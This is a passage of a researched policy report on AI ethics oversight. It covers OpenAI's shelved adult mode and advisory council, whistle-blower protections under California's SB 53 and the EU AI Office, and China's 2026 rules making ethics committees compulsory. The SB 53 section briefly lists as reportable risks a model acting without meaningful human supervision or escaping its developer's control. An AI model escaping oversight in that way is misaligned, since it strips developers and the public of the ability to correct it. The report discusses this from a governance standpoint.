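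It is unclear whether the members held a formal vote. The Decoder mentions one in its introduction, but its fuller account describes only unanimous opposition. A vote would not have changed the outcome, since the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. It had asked for their views after deciding the main question, much like the developers in Kallina and colleagues' survey who showed outsiders a prototype.

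Soon after the council raised its concern about minors, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI relied on this software and did not plan to make every user show identification. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the rate had applied to all of them, 12 million would have had access to the feature, though many would never have tried it. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof.

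Both statements may be true, but an industry-standard error rate is not very reassuring at that scale. OpenAI could reduce the error by treating everyone whose age was in doubt as a minor, but this would shut out more adults, the people the feature was meant for. The 12% also covers only the software's own mistakes, not teenagers using a parent's account, which was closer to what the council had predicted.

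Employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and people neglecting real relationships. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this proved harder than they expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI meant to limit the first version to erotic text, but that would not have solved any of these problems.

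### Why OpenAI put the feature on hold

The company missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". It said internal concerns and technical difficulties had also contributed, and insisted that adult mode was still coming.

By late March OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely, the *Financial Times* reported. According to Android Authority, OpenAI confirmed this and said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding about the product. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that in September ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and the feature had no launch date.

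The order of events suggests that the council's advice did not decide this outcome. The January warning came too late to explain the first delay, although members seem to have voiced some concerns earlier. OpenAI then kept working on the feature for about two months after all eight advisers had opposed it. If their advice had been decisive, the company would probably have stopped in January or February.

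Investors had more leverage. Some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the *Financial Times*. This challenged the business case for erotica, which Altman had reportedly suggested would increase growth and revenue. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the main risks in a document for investors. The Next Web thought the investors' objection might have been decisive. In its summary of the *Financial Times* report, heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* attributes the decision mainly to investors and internal resistance together.

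Still, there are signs that the council's advice had some effect. OpenAI promised research on emotional attachment, which was the council's first objection. If the company had been worried only about money or age checks, it could have said it was waiting for a better market or better software. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the *Financial Times* describing growing opposition based on unhealthy attachment and the exposure of minors. The council had raised both dangers in January, though employees had raised similar ones and might have done so without the council.

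The advice may also have had more influence after it became public. The *Journal* published the council's warning in March, after OpenAI had postponed the feature for the second time and before it put the feature on hold. Investors and employees could then cite eight specialists OpenAI itself had chosen. No source shows that they did, but much of the coverage used the phrase "sexy suicide coach", and OpenAI, with eight such lawsuits against it, had good reason to dislike the phrase.

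The council most likely strengthened a case that others had more power to press. That is a useful contribution from an advisory body, but it seems to have depended on someone telling a newspaper about a private meeting, and a company embarrassed by a leak can tell its advisers less next time. By contrast, DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish their criticism themselves, and Axon's board could cite a recorded vote when nine of its members resigned.

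### The council and its former members

None of the eight is known to have resigned over adult mode. But by June 2026, OpenAI's website listed only six, without Johansen and Przybylski, and gave no reason for the change. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) identified Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy.

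That month OpenAI also began moving users it identified as under 18 to a separate version of the chatbot, which does not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*). The restrictions fit the council's worry about attachment, although it is not known what part the council played in them. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult still gets the ordinary version, so the error rate of the age detection matters even without erotica.

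Johansen's appointment weakens OpenAI's argument that no single person needs to be responsible for ethics, because the company evidently saw a use for such a person in a related field. Her post covers part of what Bakalar reportedly worked on, the way people interact with AI, but its title does not suggest that it extends to machine consciousness or the ethics of developing models. As an employee, she should learn of new products earlier than the council did. But she has given up an outsider's independence, and if OpenAI revives adult mode, she may have to advise her employer on a plan she reportedly opposed as a council member.

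## Exit agreements, retaliation and the new whistle-blower rules

Chloé Bakalar has not said why she left OpenAI. Many people who left before her were not free to say much. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* described this equity as potentially worth millions of dollars.

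### OpenAI's exit agreements

The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from admitting that it existed, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, so those who had signed could not tell a journalist why they were declining to comment. An online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, tried to get round this by collecting statements from former employees who were free to speak, so that readers could guess who was not.

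Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its exit papers contained a provision for doing so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that gave OpenAI this power over equity. He may have signed without reading the clause, but he was responsible for it either way. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat would still have worked, especially on people who, as Gizmodo reported, had only a week to sign.

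On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In July, insiders complained that the company's secrecy agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. It published its whistle-blowing policy that October, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that the dispute may have contributed to that decision.

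### The letter of June 2024

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of the eleven signed anonymously. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism of its handling of risks, or punish critics by withholding equity or other benefits they have earned.
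2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its directors, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed. The signatories conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, its employees should try that first. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by the signatory William Saunders, separates trade secrets from other confidential information. A trade secret would help a competitor copy a system, but a record of an internal argument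 about safety usually would not. An employee could therefore reveal that the company had skipped a test without explaining how the model works. Some information fits both descriptions, such as a method for getting past a model's safety filter.

The signatories did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome a company's financial reasons for avoiding oversight. An ethics board is one such structure.

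### Dangers that break no law

Many American states and the federal government have had whistle-blower laws for decades, but Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call their effectiveness very uneven. Many of these laws protect only reports of illegal acts. California's general law, for example, forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of the law. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a study by the research institute LawAI.

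An engineer who discovered that a hiring program marked women down could probably report it as unlawful discrimination. An OpenAI employee who feared that erotic conversations would make lonely adults dependent on ChatGPT would have had a much weaker claim to whistle-blower protection in California, because a company may legally sell erotica to adults. Timnit Gebru's paper on language models would have fallen outside the protection because it too raised concerns about lawful conduct.

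The Dodd-Frank Act bans retaliation against people who report securities violations, but the US Supreme Court has ruled that the ban does not protect employees who report only to their employer and never to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, reports that the whistle-blower had first reported inside the company in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021. The share was 95% among the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. These figures describe different groups of people, so they do not measure how much an internal report raises the risk of retaliation, though they fit the explanation that a company can punish only the critics it knows about.

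### Who may report what under California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to protect AI whistle-blowers specifically. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. That January, LawAI knew of two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though other companies may have passed the computing threshold without announcing it. LawAI classed only OpenAI as large.

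The law gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether this means a small safety team or everyone who helps keep the company's models secure. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous flaws. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

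A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
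- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI mainly worries that these conditions will deter people, because hardly anyone can calculate how many deaths a new kind of software might cause. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large.

Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, and California's general law protects any other employee who reports one to the authorities. These protections may prove more useful than the one for reporting catastrophic risks, because large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about it. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test promised in its plan can report that violation without estimating how many people could be killed or injured.

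The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not explicitly cover going to the press, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

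If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee has shown that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The official fine of up to $10,000 matters less than these powers, because a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes.

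SB 53 offers little protection for most of the concerns an AI ethics officer handles. It would not have covered the Salesforce employees who objected to the border contract, or anyone at Axon who opposed drones in schools. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who told the San Francisco Public Press that she had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The title goes too far, because the law does create a right to report a broken safety plan.

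### The federal bill and the European channel

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would forbid employers nationwide from punishing people for reporting "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written in favour of the bill. A different committee, on health, education, labour and pensions, has to consider it first. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still there in June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. It does not appear to have advanced since.

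The companies have been divided on such laws. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, but The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistle-blower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

The European Union's AI Office already takes reports from whistle-blowers. On November 24, 2025, it opened an online channel for anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, including contractors and suppliers. They can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive the reports and must get the whistle-blower's consent before they pass identifying details to third parties. The office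 promises to confirm receipt within seven days and normally to report on the results within three months. AIWI praised the channel's policies but had advised on them, so its praise is not independent.

For its first eight months, the Commission's AI Act whistleblower channel offered secrecy but no general protection from retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations only since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, although some reports about matters such as product safety or privacy already qualified under other EU laws. The AI Office began enforcing the Act that day.

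The AI Office also welcomes reports about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An employee can therefore report something lawful, but is sure of protection only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law. An engineer in San Francisco may also use the channel, but the directive does not protect them because it covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

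### What the companies have published

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, scored eight companies' arrangements in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). These are the results for the five American ones, with a maximum of 10 in each column:

| Company | Overall | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information on outside reporting |
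|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The three Chinese companies scored 0.5 or less. The small differences among the top scores mean little, because the institute knew some of the policies only from what the companies told it. In the survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but that it was not public.

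Anthropic published part of its whistle-blowing policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. That month, AIWI reported in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs.

Anthropic's document covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so a complaint that a release broke the rules may reach the person who approved it. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to Anthropic's president instead, but an employee may not know who approved the release. Anthropic has also promised to monitor how well the whistle-blowing policy works, which AIWI says no other leading AI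 company had publicly done.

OpenAI's policy has a much wider scope. It covers concerns about any harm the company's technology might do to customers, other people or society, such as biased outputs and violations of privacy (OpenAI, 2026). It also applies to contractors. Everyone it covers may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, but unauthorised leaks to the media still count as misconduct.

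OpenAI's procedure for handling AI safety concerns is weaker than its definition of them. For misconduct such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigate it, and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no deadlines and promises no formal investigation. Instead, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If an employee had reported an objection to adult mode this way, the team could have replied that Altman was entitled to decide and had heard the objections.

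The compliance team may pass a serious concern to senior executives or to the directors' Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives employees no way to appeal if the team doesn't. AIWI also found no commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. A promise in a company policy may not be enforceable. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at any time, so their real protection comes from the law.

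### Claims of retaliation in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent retaliation claim is against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon rose to a senior position, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. According to the lawsuit, Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No ruling is known.

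Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and under the older law, saying that Grok was dangerous might not have been enough. That may explain why his lawsuit argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

Contracts can still silence people who have left. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reported that at a public event in London, she sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near the company. Her book was not mainly about AI, but a similar clause could bind someone who had worked on AI.

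There is much less evidence about the reporting channels. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its own channels, but AIWI found no AI company that regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happened to them. When AIWI asked companies in 2025 to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, replied with a cease-and-desist letter. There are also no public figures on the use of the EU channel or on reports under SB 53. The lack of data could mean that few people have used these channels, or that reports have been kept confidential.

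### An ethics board as the place to report

Schuett and colleagues' proposal that an ethics board receive such reports has some clear advantages. An engineer may trust an outside professor more than a manager or a company lawyer, who must act in the company's interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American support organisation, advises insiders to be especially wary of channels run by a legal department.

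A board could also better protect the identity of the person who raised a concern. A company can often guess who wrote an anonymous report because only a few people knew the facts in it. Suppose an engineer believes that someone has altered the hypothetical hiring program's test results to make them look better. A board member who hears of this could ask for the original results of several products as part of a routine review, without mentioning a complaint. That would work only if the board already had the right to see test results and asked for them regularly.

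The third advantage is access to directors. An ethics board that reports to the directors can bring them a warning that the chief executive has dismissed. SB 53 now gives employees of large frontier developers a similar route, but based on LawAI's description of its scope, the law placed no comparable duty on companies such as Salesforce and Axon.

The weakness of reporting concerns to an ethics board is that the company appoints and pays the board. Axon's employees could take concerns to a member of its ethics board, but the company later closed that board. A chief executive who is reported to an ethics board could also close it, and the board's files would then pass to someone else.

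California's SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports a concern to an outside board member, because that member is neither a government authority nor an employee with the power to investigate. The company could reduce this risk by making the board part of its official reporting process. It should also pay the board in advance, forbid the removal of members while a report is open, and let them pass reports to a regulator. Employees should remain free to go to the regulator first.

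With those conditions, an ethics board would be most useful for warnings that regulators have no clear duty to take up. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, even a catastrophic one. An employee who wanted to challenge OpenAI's planned adult mode in January 2026 would have had little to report to the attorney general, but the company's well-being council was discussing the plan that month. A confidential route to the council could have given its members the staff's evidence about age checks and compulsive use before they met with the company.

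## China's 2026 rules that make ethics committees compulsory

China requires companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI to have an ethics committee, whereas Microsoft and IBM set theirs up voluntarily and could close them. Companies covered by the rules must also get approval from their committee or an official review centre before they start a project that could cause ethical problems.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other national bodies issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) on March 20, 2026, with immediate effect. The ministry published the rules on April 2, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese technical standards.

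### The science ethics rules of 2023

The duty to have a committee is older than the 2026 rules. In 2022 the Communist Party and the government made universities, laboratories and companies mainly responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the policy as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. In September 2023 ten national bodies turned the policy into detailed rules for all the sciences, available in English in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023) reported that these bodies wanted to clear up confusion about who was responsible for ethics reviews and how to conduct them.

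The 2023 rules, which took effect that December, require an institution to set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as medicine, the life sciences or AI and its research touches "sensitive" ethical areas. They also list seven kinds of research that need a further review by outside experts. Four are in biology or medicine, such as growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells. The other three are in AI, and the 2026 rules repeat those three almost unchanged. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, published in a Chinese medical ethics journal, credit the 2023 rules with introducing this expert review.

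The 2026 rules adapt the procedure to AI. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the new ones don't cover.

### Who needs a committee and who sits on it

An August 2025 draft required a committee only of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" (English text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, 2026). That would have excused many small companies. The final version drops the phrase and refers to the duty in the 2023 rules. That reference suggests the duty applies only to "sensitive" research, a word neither set of rules defines. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, concludes instead that every company developing AI must have a committee.

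The duty to submit projects for review is broader, covering any AI research or development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company without a committee, or with one that is not capable of the review, must send the project to a service centre. Provincial governments and ministries may create these centres within existing institutions. The centres need full-time staff and also train and advise companies. They should be most useful to small companies, which would struggle to fill a committee.

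A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five must attend a full meeting, though SESEC gives five as the typical minimum membership. The 2023 rules also call for members of different sexes and some from other organisations. Members serve for up to five years and can stand again. A decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present, so at a meeting of five, two members can block a project.

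The company must provide the committee with staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to let it work independently. Members must withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest, and anyone who obstructs a review breaks the rules. But the rules do not specify who appoints the members or how many must be outsiders. They also do not forbid a company from firing an employee who votes against its project.

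### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to develop software for driverless lorries in a port. The project leader files a plan with the company's ethics committee. The plan must explain who will do the work, who is paying for it, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the company will test the software and who will use it. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical standards.

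The draft would have required the risk assessment to cover misuse and abuse of the technology, but the final version mentions only the risks of its expected use. The change makes little difference for the lorries, but it would matter for a product like Microsoft's voice-imitation software, which is most dangerous when fraudsters use it.

If documents are missing, the committee must tell the project leader about all of them at the same time. It then chooses a review procedure. If a project is no riskier than everyday life, the chair can ask two members to review it, but it goes to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. Driverless lorries could kill someone, so this project goes to a full meeting under the ordinary procedure.

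The members have to consider six subjects. The questions in the last column are examples:

| Subject | What the committee considers | A question about the lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Whether the work has scientific and social value and its benefits justify the risks | Are they likely to prevent more accidents than they cause? |
| Fairness | Whether the data and design are reasonable, and what the company has done to prevent bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Do the cameras recognise all workers equally well? |
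| Control | Whether the system can cope with unusual conditions and people can intervene | Can a docker stop a lorry in thick fog? |
| Transparency | Whether the company explains the system's purpose, workings and risks | Do dockers know how a lorry will react to them? |
| Accountability | Whether records make it possible to trace what happened | Could an investigator find out why a lorry failed to brake? |
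| Privacy | Whether the company protects personal data | Who can watch the video of people at work? |

Privacy was not a separate subject in the draft.

The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, requires another review. A company told to add a stop button that dockers can reach from the ground therefore has to come back and show that it has done so.

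A project leader who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee has seven working days to decide again. The rules provide no appeal to the chief executive, who settled the dispute in the invented example of the hiring program.

The lorries then need an expert review, because they belong to one of the three kinds of high-risk AI on the official list:

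- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or influence social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk

Most companies apply to their provincial government for this review, while enterprises owned by the central government apply to a ministry. The authority appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may belong to the committee that approved the project. The panel has 30 days to examine whether the approval was lawful and reasonable. It needs a two-thirds majority to approve or reject the project, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion. Together, the two reviews could take 60 days, or longer if the committee extends its deadline. The authority may pass the expert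 review to a service centre, but not to one that carried out the first review, a safeguard that was missing from the draft.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks. The committee should normally check a project at least every six months if it is on the high-risk list, and every 12 months if it is not. It can suspend or end the project if necessary.

Many chatbots and recommendation systems may not need the expert review, although a committee or service centre still has to approve them. Companies already have to register such products or get official permission for them, and the rules waive the expert review if that process covers ethics. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司) presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The waiver could exempt many of the products that influence public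 opinion from expert review, including some with the most users.

AI companies also have a practical reason to keep an active ethics committee, because having one became a vital criterion for registering their algorithms, according to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun.

### Penalties

The 2026 rules set no fines of their own and refer instead to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The draft had named only the last of these laws.

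The 2023 rules are clearer about what counts as a violation. A company may not start work without approval, go beyond what the committee approved, forge documents or interfere with a review. Committee members can also be punished for neglecting their duties or falsifying material to help a project pass review. Serious cases can lead to claims for damages or criminal prosecution.

The penalty a company faces for never forming a committee is unclear. The 2023 rules do not list this as a specific violation, though it could come under "other actions" that break them, and the penalty would depend on which of the other laws applied. Institutions are mainly responsible for investigating internal violations, but a higher authority takes over if the institution or its leaders are under suspicion.

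### The pilot programme of 2026

On May 9 the ministry announced a pilot programme in provinces that already had national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted it.

Each province was to nominate one or two cities for the pilot, which ran from June 1 to November 30, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The cities were to help organisations set up committees, build service centres and try out the procedure on real projects. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews. The plan also called for more than five technical standards and a database of ethical risks. The ministry would check progress every month, and successful regions would get publicity and preferential funding.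 The prospect of funding gives cities a reason to produce reviews and standards quickly, even if the quality is poor.

So far, little evidence shows how well companies comply. In August, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister, told a press conference that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, but Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives no figures for them. The pilot ended only days ago, and no public count of committees, approvals or refusals is known. The government should be able to produce one, because institutions must register each committee within 30 days of creating it and report on its work by March 31 every year. The number of refusals would be especially useful because it could show whether committees use their new power.

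### South Korea's voluntary committees

Unlike China's rules, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on January 22, 2026, does not require private organisations to set up AI ethics committees. Article 28 only permits them to, so Korean companies, like American ones, can choose not to have one. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) describes the law as one that "encourages the creation of AI ethics committees".

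The Korean law nevertheless defines risky AI more broadly than China's list for expert review does. Its "high-impact" category includes systems that judge people for jobs or loans, assess schoolchildren, or analyse faces in criminal investigations. It would cover the hypothetical hiring program, which China's list probably would not, because the program threatens careers rather than health or safety. A Chinese company selling it would need approval from its own committee but no second opinion from outside experts.

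### What a legal duty adds

Google and Axon were free to close their outside boards, but a Chinese company that closed its committee would still need a service centre's approval for its next risky project. Its competitors in China would face the same requirement, so it would not lose business to them by submitting to review. This supports the view of Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned from Axon's board, that ethics needs law as a backstop.

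The Chinese rules also require an earlier review. Developers in Kallina and colleagues' survey mostly consulted outsiders too late to change a product's purpose. Under the rules, a project leader has to explain the purpose, data and intended users when applying for review. A committee could have asked at that stage why the hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, although the rules would not have ensured that a member thought to ask.

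The most important change is that committees gain the power to refuse projects. The rules make an internal committee's decisions legally binding by making it unlawful to go ahead without its approval. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be very difficult or impossible for a company to make such decisions binding itself. A chief executive can still pressure the members but cannot lawfully overrule them. The expert panel can't overrule a refusal either, because it sees only projects that have passed the first review.

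These requirements delay projects, and two months is a long time for a company racing its competitors. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, argued that AI needs a regulatory environment that encourages innovation and accepts failure. The simplified procedure reduces the delay for minor projects, but each committee decides which projects count as minor. Members who want to please management may classify too many projects as minor, much as a product team at Meta might understate a risk in a questionnaire.

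A legal requirement also cannot make a company want advice. A company that sets up a committee only because it has to may appoint people who approve everything, and an inspector who checks their qualifications will find nothing wrong.

### Independence from the employer and the state

The company pays for its committee, and most of the members can be its own employees. Under the 2023 rules, a full meeting had to include members from each required group, apparently with people from other organisations among them. The 2026 rules refer instead to members with different kinds of expertise, so it seems a company could hold a valid meeting without any outsiders. Requiring at least one outsider to attend would close this gap. Members who work for the company could also have the same protection from dismissal as EU data protection officers.

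Service centres have a similar problem. A centre can advise a company on preparing a project and then review that project, because the rules only bar it from doing both the first review and the expert review. A centre that has told a client how to reduce a project's risks will find it awkward to reject that project.

The committees are even less independent of the state. Government bodies wrote the criteria, and they supervise the service centres, appoint the expert panels and punish violations. A committee that refused to approve surveillance software for the police would be defying a customer that is part of the government regulating it. The reviews are also meant to protect "public order". In its introduction to the draft, CSET says part of the aim is to ensure that AI does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". That is CSET's wording, not the ministry's, but the list of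 high-risk AI gives it some support. An app could need an expert review because it helped people organise a protest.

The rules also focus on research and development. It is unclear whether a company would need a new review to sell finished software to a particular customer, which was the issue in Salesforce's border contract.

### Secrecy and box-ticking

Committees report to the government rather than the public. Institutions must publish their review procedures, but the rules do not require them to publish decisions or the reasons for them. Members need permission to disclose unpublished information they learn during a review. A member who resigned over the driverless lorries might not be free to explain why, whereas DeepMind Health's reviewers could speak openly to the press.

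Employees, like anyone else, may report a violation to the institution or the authorities, and the committee must accept complaints and help investigate them. This is close to Schuett and colleagues' idea of an ethics board as a contact point for whistle-blowers. However, neither the 2023 nor the 2026 rules forbid retaliation against people who complain.

The criteria also make it easy to approve a project whose safeguards don't work. For example, the committee has to consider whether the company has taken measures to prevent bias, but the rules set no limit on how much bias may remain. In the invented hiring case, a committee could record that the engineers had deleted the applicants' sex from the data and approve the program even though it still failed its fairness test.

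Some Chinese experts see the same weakness. In November 2026, at the founding of the country's first national academic society for science ethics, Professor Jiang Xiaojuan said the field had enough consensus but too little action. She said its principles were hard to apply because they lacked specific standards of measurement (刘, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Yicai reported in April that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industrial and information technology sector, wants to turn abstract principles into measurable technical indicators.

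Numerical limits would make it harder to approve a program that had clearly failed a test, but they would be less effective at preventing a harm that nobody had thought to measure. The hospital algorithm, for example, would have met a numerical standard based on costs.

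## What the cases share and where they differ

Chinese law lets a company's ethics committee block a project, while most of the bodies that Western companies set up for themselves could only advise. The bodies also differed in when they saw a product, what they could publish and how they ended:

| Body | Who appointed it | When it saw a product | Could it stop one? | Could it publish? | Who could remove members | What became of it |
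|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Google | Never, as it did not meet | No stated power | No, Google planned a summary | Google | Closed after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | At any time, but only after the first hospital project had begun | No | Yes, freely | Not stated | Closed when the unit moved to Google |
| Google's Ethical AI team | Google | When product teams involved it | No | Only with approval | Google | Lost both leaders and got a new head |
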